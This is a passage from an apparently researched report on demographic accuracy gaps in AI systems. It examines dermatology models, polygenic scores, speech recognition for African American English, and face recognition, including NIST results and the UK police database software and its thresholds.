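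Other evidence also suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the disease. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a skin-image program that was right for 17% of patients with the darkest skin type, compared with a reported 69.9% for lighter skin. Its accuracy on the darkest skin was 80% for dermatitis and 0% for fungal infections. Collecting only pictures of cancer on dark skin will not fix the failure on fungal infections. Kunwor and colleagues found that a model already trained on a wide range of skin conditions could reach 41% balanced accuracy on unfamiliar diseases with just ten labelled images per category.

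Newer models still have skin-tone gaps. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a model that generates text about skin images. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) found that the medical models MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med both scored lowest on the darkest skin type, at 28.1% and 9.8% respectively.

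### How a genetic risk score works

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease, or a trait such as height, from many genetic variants. Most of these variants have tiny effects. The score is a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where each *x* is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each β is that variant's estimated effect. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which look through the genomes of many people for variants that are more common in those with the disease. The participants in these studies are in effect the score's training set.

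Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, found that about 79% of participants in genetic studies were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. They used European data to build polygenic scores for 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements, and tested them in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Accuracy was lower than for people of European descent by an average factor of 1.6 for Hispanic or Latino Americans, 1.7 for South Asians, 2.5 for East Asians and 4.9 for Africans.

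One reason is that a study usually detects a marker rather than the variant that causes the change in risk. A marker is a variant that people tend to inherit along with the causal one. Suppose the causal variant adds one point of risk. In one population, 90% of chromosomes with the marker also have the causal variant, compared with 10% of those without it. The marker then appears to add 0.8 points. In another population the figures are 60% and 40%, so the marker appears to add only 0.2 points. A score that uses the first estimate will overstate the marker's effect fourfold in the second population, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both.

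Variants also differ in how common they are. In a simple model, a variant with frequency *p* and effect β accounts for

2*p*(1 − *p*)β²

of the variation in a trait. With the same effect, a variant with a frequency of 40% accounts for about five times as much variation as one with a frequency of 5%. Studies of Europeans therefore tend to find variants that are common in Europeans and miss those that matter more elsewhere. Variants of the gene *APOL1*, for example, have a link to kidney failure that researchers found in people of African descent.

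Biology can also differ between populations, but a score can lose accuracy even when the biology is the same. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that the genetic basis of schizophrenia is nearly identical in East Asians and Europeans, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlations between British and Japanese people were lower for height (0.69) and body mass index (0.75). Differences in environment and in how doctors define a disease can also reduce a score's accuracy.

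### Equal numbers of British and Japanese people

Martin and colleagues tested the effect of the training population by running association studies on equal numbers of British and Japanese people. Scores generally worked better for each population when they came from its own data. Neither set of scores worked well for British people of African descent.

The experiment supports the claim that missing data causes much of the gap, because the group with the advantage changed when the training population changed. It does not measure the effect precisely, because the datasets also differed in the quality of their diagnoses and measurements. The Japanese data came from hospital patients, while the British volunteers were healthier than average.

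Martin and colleagues report that even studies much smaller than the largest European ones can greatly improve prediction for people whose ancestry is similar to the participants'. But the share of participants without European ancestry had stagnated or fallen since late 2014. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports that 95.2% of participants were European by February 2023. This figure and the earlier 79% may have been calculated differently, so the gap between them does not prove that the imbalance grew by 16 percentage points.

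### Speech recognition for Black Americans

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender.

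The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' recordings, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

Speech recognition systems of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts likely sequences of words. To find out which was responsible for the gap, the researchers first checked vocabulary. At least 98% of the words spoken by each group appeared somewhere in each system's output, so unknown words could not explain the gap. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers then tested three public ones instead. The Black speakers' words were easier for all three to predict, perhaps because they used fewer different words.

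The strongest evidence came from 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". The five systems' average error rate was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the words were identical, the difference had to come from the sound, which points to the acoustic model.

Koenecke and colleagues thought a shortage of recordings of Black speakers was the likely cause, but they had no access to the training data. All the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may also have contributed. Among the Black speakers, however, recordings with more features of African American English had higher error rates. Speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few of these features, had error rates close to those of the white speakers.

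### What Google gained from more recordings

Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, provide evidence about the training data for one Google speech recognition system. Only 5% of its original human-transcribed recordings came from southern states, and a classifier identified only 2% of those as African American English. Those made up one recording in a thousand, although more than 30 million Americans speak the dialect every day.

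The researchers used the classifier and rough location data to find about 8.4 million more recordings, then fine-tuned the system on them. The table shows word error rates before and after fine-tuning. The relative gap is how much higher, in percent, the error rate is for African American English than for other speech.

| Test | Other speech | African American English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
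| Southern recordings | 5.2% → 5.2% | 6.5% → 6.0% | 25% → 15% |
| Recordings from 70 large urban areas | 4.3% → 4.4% | 6.6% → 6.4% | 54% → 45% |
| Identical phrases | 1.2% → 1.3% | 2.1% → 1.8% | 75% → 38% |

The added data helped but did not close the gap. Another version, fine-tuned only on the southern recordings, had a relative gap of 11% on the southern test. It looked fairer partly because its error rate for other speech had risen to 5.5%. Its error rate for African American English was 6.1%, slightly worse than that of the version trained on all the new recordings.

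Errors in the training transcripts may have limited the improvement. A larger speech recognition model, not human listeners, transcribed the new recordings, so any dialect words it transcribed incorrectly became incorrect labels in the training data. The researchers also used the same classifier to choose the training and test recordings, so the results may not apply to speakers whose dialect the classifier failed to recognise.

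### Newer tests of speech recognition

Regional accents do not seem to explain the whole racial gap. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial speech recognition systems, as they stood in 2022, on Black and white speakers from the same region, the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's system had the same error rate for both. The study included only four people from each group, and they read words from a list, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap in ordinary conversation.

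Grammar may matter more than the results for identical phrases suggested. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance more than shortening a word such as "test" to "tes'". Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors linked to these two features. Recordings chosen only by speakers' race could therefore miss some of the speech that causes errors.

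In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 to measure progress over time. They did not test African American English, and most of the accents were those of second-language English speakers. The gap between the standard accent and the accent with the most errors shrank significantly in only two of eight test sets. For some accents, a newer system's error rate was up to 65 percentage points higher than an older one's.

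These systems came from different companies and had different purposes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data. It still shows that a newer model is not necessarily better for everyone. The companies could easily have missed such failures, since only 12 of the 61 benchmark tests in their technical reports accounted for accents.

### Why adding data worked better for skin than for speech or genes

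The skin cancer models could build on what they had learned from thousands of images of light skin. In Rolf and colleagues' terms, they benefited from everyone's data and needed relatively few examples from the missing group. The new photographs also had better labels than most skin images, because each diagnosis came from a biopsy. Google added far more examples but used another model's transcripts as labels. The tasks are too different to show that labels explain the contrast. Comparing human and automatic transcripts of the same recordings could test this for speech.

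Balancing the data may not be enough even when the labels are accurate. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a speech recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still worked better for some dialects than others. In dermatology, a dataset with balanced skin tones can still lack the diseases that a clinic's patients have.

Genetic scores have a more basic limitation, because a study can't estimate the effect of a variant that hardly any of its participants carry, however good its diagnoses or statistical methods are. Researchers can still reuse European estimates for variants that are common in several populations and have the same markers in each.

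## Does training data explain the errors of face recognition?

Adding suitable data closed the gap between groups for skin cancer models and narrowed it for speech recognition. For face recognition, the answer depends on whether the error is a false positive (a match between two different people) or a false negative (a missed match). The gaps are much larger for false positives, and the two types of error seem to have partly different causes.

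### How a face matcher learns

Face matchers are neural networks, and the list of numbers they produce for each face is called a vector. ArcFace, a matcher common in research, takes an image of 112 by 112 pixels and produces 512 numbers, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of experiments at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame. The similarity score of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*:

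similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

One way to train the network is to show it three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The loss is

max(0, d_same − d_different + m)

where d_same is the distance between the two vectors of the same person, d_different is the distance from one of them to the stranger's vector, and m is a safety margin. The loss falls to zero only when the stranger is farther away by at least m. Other methods make the network name the person in each photograph from a list of thousands, and developers discard the naming layer afterwards. All of them pull photographs of one person together and push different people apart.

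If the training set contains few people from some group, the network gets little training in telling them apart. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme case of a training set with only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn to tell Black people apart.

Suppose the training set has 990 people from group A and ten from group B. The network has to distinguish each member of group B from 990 members of group A but from only nine other members of group B. A feature that everyone in group B shares and group A lacks, such as a skin colour, is enough for nearly all of these distinctions. The network may therefore give new members of group B similar vectors and mistake one person for another.

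A little crowding can cause many false positives. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers from group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the system counts any score above 0.4 as a match. About one pair in 32,000 will match. If pairs of strangers from group B score 0.1 higher on average, about one pair in 740 will match, 43 times as many. Developers set the threshold far out in the tail of the curve to keep false positives rare, and there a small shift in the average greatly changes the share of pairs that match.

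In 2017, some Chinese owners of the iPhone X reported that other people's faces could unlock their phones. A face recognition system can make this kind of error if it represents different people's faces with vectors that are too close together, although the reports do not show what caused these errors.

### What NIST measured in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The US government had taken the photographs for visas, immigration applications, border crossings and police records.

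False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. In the good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and old people had more false positives than middle-aged adults. In American police mugshots, the rate was highest for American Indians.

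False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and the group with the higher rate varied. The choice of algorithm mattered more, since some missed fewer than 0.5% of true matches and others more than 10%.

A few developers submitted search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. One of these, from the Japanese company NEC, was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. These results show that an accurate search algorithm can avoid the gap, but better training data may not be the reason. A search algorithm can use the faces in its gallery to adjust its scores, which a one-to-one matcher cannot do.

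### The gaps since then

NIST still tests new algorithms. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, in one-to-one tests it sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 pairs of strangers match overall, then compares strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

The Federation of American Scientists used NIST's results to compare groups on the algorithm that was most accurate in March 2025. Eastern European men between 35 and 50 had the lowest false positive rate, and the rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times higher. The algorithm wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of these women. The gaps between broader groups were smaller. Across the ten most accurate algorithms, the false positive rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for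 those aged 20 to 35.

The figure of 358 compares the extremes of many small groups, so chance probably inflates it. Cameras and lighting may also differ between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false positive. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his firm sees a racial gap of about a factor of 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but he may also be measuring different photographs.

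When algorithms search a large gallery, the gap in false positives between groups varies widely from one algorithm to another. In the most uneven example in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as Eastern European women. In another, West African women had about 19 times as many as Eastern European women. In the most even example, the gap was no more than threefold.

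The make-up of the gallery accounts for some of this, because it held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If the algorithms simply compare the probe with every face in turn, the larger number of East Asian women accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a roughly 60-fold gap in each comparison. West African women had fewer possible false matches in the gallery, so on the same assumption their 19-fold gap in searches implies a gap of about 50-fold in each comparison.

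Companies have had mixed success in narrowing these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight developers that each submitted at least four versions of a leading algorithm. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their ratios for region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other companies' results were mixed. Meanwhile, the algorithms became more accurate overall. Between 2020 and 2025, the best false negative rate in NIST's one-to-one test fell by a factor of three.

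### Algorithms from East Asia

The strongest evidence that training data affects commercial products comes from comparing algorithms developed in different countries. Grother and colleagues found that some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. If East Asian faces were harder for any algorithm to tell apart, these algorithms should have had trouble with them too.

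The developers' location is only a stand-in for their training data, which NIST did not see. When NIST announced the results, Patrick Grother called them "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but repeated that the study had not investigated causes. On its results page, NIST likewise writes only that under-representation in the training data "can" shift a group's scores.

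An earlier test had found a similar pattern. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used 13 algorithms from a 2006 competition. They combined the scores of the five from China, Japan and Korea, and separately combined those of the eight from France, Germany and the United States. The algorithms compared photographs taken in studio lighting with photographs taken in places like corridors. At the low false positive rates that security systems need, the East Asian combination recognised East Asian faces better, and the Western combination recognised white faces better.

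People also tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately, which psychologists call the other-race effect. It seems to come from experience, and it begins in infancy.

Phillips and colleagues also compared the algorithms with 26 students, using 80 pairs of faces matched for age and sex. This time both combinations did better on white faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western one. A shared training set may explain this. All the developers had taken part in an earlier challenge and had probably trained on its photographs, 70% of which showed white people and 22% East Asians. Phillips and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the training sets. The algorithms also predate the neural networks that developers now use, so the finding is more useful as support for NIST's later result than as evidence about current products.

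### Training on equal numbers of men and women

Researchers who build their own matchers can control the training data. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained a network 42 times for *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), using two collections of photographs, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. The table gives results for their most accurate combination of collection and loss function, tested on mugshots of white Americans. Every training set had about 1.9 million photographs, and the threshold allowed one false positive in 100,000 comparisons.

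| Women's share of training set | True matches missed, women | True matches missed, men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 2.3% | 9.1% |

Raising the proportion of women in the training set from zero to 50% halved the share of women's matches that the network missed. But the network trained only on women still missed women's matches at over four times the rate at which the network trained only on men missed men's matches. A shortage of women in the training set cannot explain that difference.

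Across all the combinations, men had the higher accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons after training on equal numbers. With the best combination, the gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training set. (The paper's abstract states that a mostly male set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion do not support this.)

Balancing a dataset by removing photographs can hurt the group it is meant to help. The larger of the two collections had 3.7 million photographs of men and 1.9 million of women. When Albiero and colleagues removed half the men's photographs, their best method went from missing 0.6% of white women's matches to missing 0.9%. The number of women's photographs had not changed, so the extra photographs of men had apparently helped the network to recognise women. But with the simplest loss function, the balanced set worked better for both sexes.

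Cherepanova and colleagues found similar limits when they trained networks to search a gallery of faces. Accuracy for each sex improved most as its share of the people in the training set rose from zero to 10%, with smaller gains after that. The accuracy gap between the sexes closed only when about 90% of the people in the training set were women. For one type of network, adding women improved accuracy for women less than adding men improved it for men.

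### Training on different races

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained ArcFace on one racial category at a time and tested it on pairs of faces from all four. The table shows the percentage of pairs it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
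|---|---|---|---|---|
| African faces | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian faces | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian faces | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian faces | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

Training data clearly affects the errors of face recognition. Accuracy on African faces was 14 percentage points higher after training on African faces than after training on Caucasian ones. But for both Asian and Indian faces, matchers trained on African or Caucasian faces did better than those trained on the same category as the faces being tested.

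The quality of the photographs may be the reason. The training collection had equal numbers of people in each category, but the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture than those in the test photographs did. A collection with balanced numbers can therefore still be poor training data for some groups.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared 89 training sets with different racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured fairness by the variance in accuracy across the four racial categories, which is zero if accuracy is the same for all four. With equal shares, the variance was 13.5. With 30% African faces and about 23% from each other category, it fell to 8.2, and average accuracy stayed at 75%. They concluded that a skewed training set can be fairer than a balanced one.

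The evidence for that mix is weak. Another mix, with 28% African faces and slightly different shares of the other groups, had a variance of 12.2, so chance may explain much of the apparent improvement. A low variance can also mean that a matcher is equally poor for everyone. The large differences in the table are more reliable, because Gwilliam and colleagues repeated those experiments five times and the results barely changed.

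The number of people in a dataset may also matter less than how well it covers each one. In another experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 photographs of people from one racial category to a training set. Accuracy nearly always rose more when the photographs showed people already in the set than when they showed new people.

### Light, camera angle and hair

A poor photograph can cause a false negative however good the training data is. According to NIST, too little light can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, and too much can wash out those of a fair-skinned person. NIST also notes that a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall and very short people from an unusual angle.

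The 2019 results support this explanation. Grother and colleagues found that Black people had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and equipment. In the poorer photographs from border crossings, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST had not retrained the algorithms between the tests, so their training data cannot account for the reversal. But the two sets showed different people, and the time between a person's photographs may also have differed.

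Hair can also hide part of a face. One experiment in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* used software to label the visible part of the face in each photograph. In most mugshots of women, this part took up 25% to 45% of the image, compared with 45% to 70% for men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their faces tended to be smaller.

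The researchers then covered the outer parts of all the images and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face. Among both Black and white Americans, women's false negative rate fell to men's level or slightly below it. In a collection of Asian celebrities, the gap only narrowed. The researchers used the same matcher throughout, and it had been trained mainly on men, so a male-dominated training set does not by itself produce a gap in false negatives.

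This does not contradict the training experiment, in which adding women to the training data halved the share of women's matches that the network missed. A network trained on more women may handle long hair better. In practice, asking people to pull back their hair at a passport gate might also help, whereas hiding part of men's faces to match women's does not help anyone.

The evidence about make-up is weaker. Albiero and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which the matcher still told men apart better than it did women after they controlled for make-up, hair over the forehead, head position and expression.

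### Do women look more alike to the software?

Women still had more false positives after the researchers equalised the visible area of the face. To find out why, they grouped the vectors of different people, starting with the closest. Women's vectors merged into groups at shorter distances than men's. This difference was largest among Black Americans, who also had the largest gap in false positives between the sexes. It was almost absent among the Asian celebrities, who had hardly any gap in false positives.

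*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* concludes that women's faces are inherently more similar to one another than men's are. The experiment cannot establish this, because it measured distances between vectors from a matcher trained mainly on men, and a shortage of women in the training set would also make women's vectors closer together. A better test would repeat the measurement with a matcher trained only on women.

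The same researchers had trained two networks on equal numbers of men and women, and the scores for true and false pairs were still closer together for women than for men, so a shortage of women in the training data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They found no sign that simple anatomy explains it either. Using 1,618 images of 583 women and 480 men, they compared the sexes after matching the proportions of their faces, and separately after making the height of men's faces vary about as little as women's. Neither step noticeably changed the gap. They did not test subtler features, such as the shape of the nose.

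Researchers also tested whether dark skin causes false positives. From mugshots of Black men, they picked pairs of strangers whose similarity scores just reached the threshold at which one comparison in 10,000 gives a false positive, and pairs with middling scores. If dark skin caused the errors, it should have been more common among the high-scoring pairs. For both of the matchers they used, human raters found almost the same range of skin tones in the two groups. A second study corrected the colours in the photographs and got the same result.

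These findings contradict the common claim that face recognition gets steadily worse as skin gets darker. But they cover only part of that claim, because the photographs included no women and almost no light skin. Skin tone could still help explain the gap in error rates between Black and white people, even if it does not explain which Black men the software confuses.

### Does the design of the network matter?

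In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) kept the training data balanced by sex and varied the network. In 355 runs, they trained 29 designs with different settings on two collections of celebrity photographs.

They gave each test photograph a rank, the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than the nearest one of the same person. A rank of 0 means that the network found the right person first. Their measure of unfairness was

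rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

Among reasonably accurate networks, disparity was only weakly correlated with overall error, so choosing the most accurate network does not guarantee choosing the fairest. The correlation was 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

Dooley and colleagues used a program to search 729 variants of one design, along with different training settings. On one dataset, it found networks with an error rate of 3% to 4%, and none of the standard designs with an error rate below 10% matched them on both accuracy and disparity.

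They conclude that bias is inherent in the design of the network, and cite a finding that networks show similar gaps even before training. Their experiment does not establish this. The photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, but the two groups could still differ in hair, lighting and pose, which even an untrained network processes. The results show that design affects the size of the gap, but not that it creates the gap. Rank also involves no threshold, so it does not measure the false positives that NIST found.

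### Race and sex may need different explanations

False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. The differences between groups reverse when mugshots are replaced by border photographs, and for women, false negatives depend largely on how much of the face is visible. False positives occur even in excellent photographs, so better cameras will not remove them. The way the network represents faces is a more likely cause than photo quality.

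Training data is a plausible main cause of the racial gap in false positives. The gap between East Asian and white faces disappeared or reversed in some algorithms from China, which a fixed difference in anatomy cannot easily explain. Phillips and colleagues cite reviews of experiments with people, which found no evidence that faces of any race are inherently harder to tell apart.

The evidence that training data explains the errors is weaker for sex. Grother and colleagues found more false positives for women with most algorithms and most sets of photographs. Most developers may have trained on too many men, but networks trained on equal numbers of men and women were still worse at telling women apart. There is even less evidence on age, because none of these training experiments varied it.

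In its 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists similarly concludes that extreme imbalance in the data clearly produces biased results. It is less sure how much of the gap in current commercial systems comes from the data, since companies keep their training sets secret.

The published experiments also don't report the most important measurement, which is how changing the racial mix of the training set affects each group's false positives at one shared threshold. NIST found gaps of 10 to 100 times between groups on this measure. Albiero and colleagues instead counted missed matches at a fixed false positive rate, and Gwilliam and colleagues combined both types of error into one accuracy figure. Cherepanova and colleagues looked at which face came first in a search, as did Dooley and colleagues. A company with a large training set could run the missing experiment by retraining its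 matcher on several sets of the same size but different racial mixes, then testing each version on passport-quality photographs.

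## Do thresholds and police practice matter more than the algorithm?

Police forces cannot retrain the face recognition software they buy, but they can choose its threshold and decide what officers do with a match.

British police can search for an unknown face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in police custody. An officer submits a picture, typically from CCTV, a phone or social media, and the software returns a list of similar faces. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this software, forces run about 25,000 searches a month, and officers must look for other evidence before they act on a match.

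### Testing the police database's software

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and film extras. The gallery also contained about 180,000 police photographs of other people, called filler images, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The equal numbers kept the make-up of the gallery from skewing the results.

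In 3,513 searches, the gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the laboratory checked whether the software found it. In another 3,914 searches, the gallery contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any face the software returned was a false positive.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns a list of faces when the person is not in the gallery, and all of them are wrong. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The second column gives the share of volunteers' photographs that the software found when they were in the gallery, and the columns after it give the share of searches for absent people that produced a false positive.

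| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

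Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed nearly 90% of the false positives for Black women but lost 16 correct matches per 1,000. Raising it to 0.90 removed the remaining false positives but lost another 55 per 1,000.

At a threshold of 0.70, Black women had about five times as many false positives as white women, a gap of 57 percentage points. At 0.80, the gap shrank to 10 points, but the ratio rose to almost 100.

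The highest threshold, 0.90, also created a gap between groups in missed matches. The software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and a miss harms their families.

Skin colour alone does not explain the false positives, since Black men had a rate of only 0.4% at the 0.80 threshold. The rate also varied with age. It was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over, whereas in NIST's tests older people had more false positives than middle-aged adults. The laboratory tested a finished product made by Cognitec and did not examine its training data, so the results cannot show whether a shortage of Black women's faces in that data caused the gap.

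### How reliable are the figures?

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Their rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which is about how much the rate would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the test with other volunteers. The true rate is probably between 5% and 15%.

The laboratory ran nearly ten searches per volunteer, for a total of about 590 searches for Black women. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 percentage points. It was twice that, probably because a woman who resembles someone in the gallery tends to resemble them in most of her photographs.

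Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report a false positive rate for Black women almost 100 times that for white women. This ratio is uncertain because the white women's rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one false positive in 800 searches. The existence of a gap is much more certain. If the software treated white volunteers and the others alike, a difference as large as the one at the 0.80 threshold would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

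Finding no false positives at 0.90 doesn't rule them out. If one Black woman in 20 had a lookalike in the gallery who scored above 0.90, a test of 60 Black women would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time.

The real database also has about 100 times as many photographs as the test gallery. If the software compares the probe with each face in turn, the overall false positive rate of 0.2% at 0.85 would become

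1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁶ ≈ 19%

with 19 million photographs. This is only a rough guide, because not all search algorithms work this way, but police would probably need a higher threshold than the test suggests.

### Whom the police search for

The six groups are unequally represented among the people police look for. In arrest figures the National Physical Laboratory used for comparison, 69% of those arrested from these groups were white men and 1% were Black women.

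If police ran 1,000 searches with that mix for people who are not in the gallery, about 692 would be for white men and 10 for Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, the rates in the table give about 58 false positives for white men and 7 for Black women. If the searches were split equally among the six groups, there would be about 14 false positives for white men and 119 for Black women.

The laboratory did a similar calculation for the faces that wrongly came top of the list, most of which belonged to the same group as the person in the probe. Black women made up 37% of these faces with an equal mix of searches and 9% with the arrest mix. White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias.

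The second set of figures still showed the algorithm's bias, because Black women made up 9% of the false top matches but only 1% of the searches. The shares would also change in the real database, which is not balanced by sex or ethnicity.

How much an officer should trust a match depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. If police ran 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80 and half the women were in the database, the rates from the test would give about 497 searches that return the right face and 50 that return only wrong ones. If only 100 of the women were in the database, about 99 searches would return the right face and 89 only wrong ones, so nearly half the matches would be wrong. For white women, with 100 in the database, the figures would be 99 and 1.

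### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

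This is the best evidence of how a stricter threshold affects police searches, but it does not show how many useful leads police lost. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of correct matches. A three-quarters fall in the number of candidates therefore means either that most of the lost candidates were the wrong person or that police pictures are so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that correct matches get low scores too. To find out which, the council would have to follow up a sample of the lost candidates and count how many were the right person.

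Pete Fussey, who formerly served as an independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, said the episode raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match.

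### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office, which oversees policing, published the laboratory's findings in December 2025. According to the *Summary*, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". The ministry pointed out that a trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the faces by eye. It had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police had reissued their guidance.

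The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. But the *Summary* puts the share of correct matches at the police setting at over 99%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database gave a false positive. The bias therefore seems to appear in ordinary police searches.

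The ministry said that police can use the replacement at settings with no significant variation between groups, but this does not ensure that they will. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory also found no statistically significant difference in false positives for the old software, yet forces chose a lower one.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

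### The 2026 inspection and the planned law

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate itself had earlier told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing any investigation.

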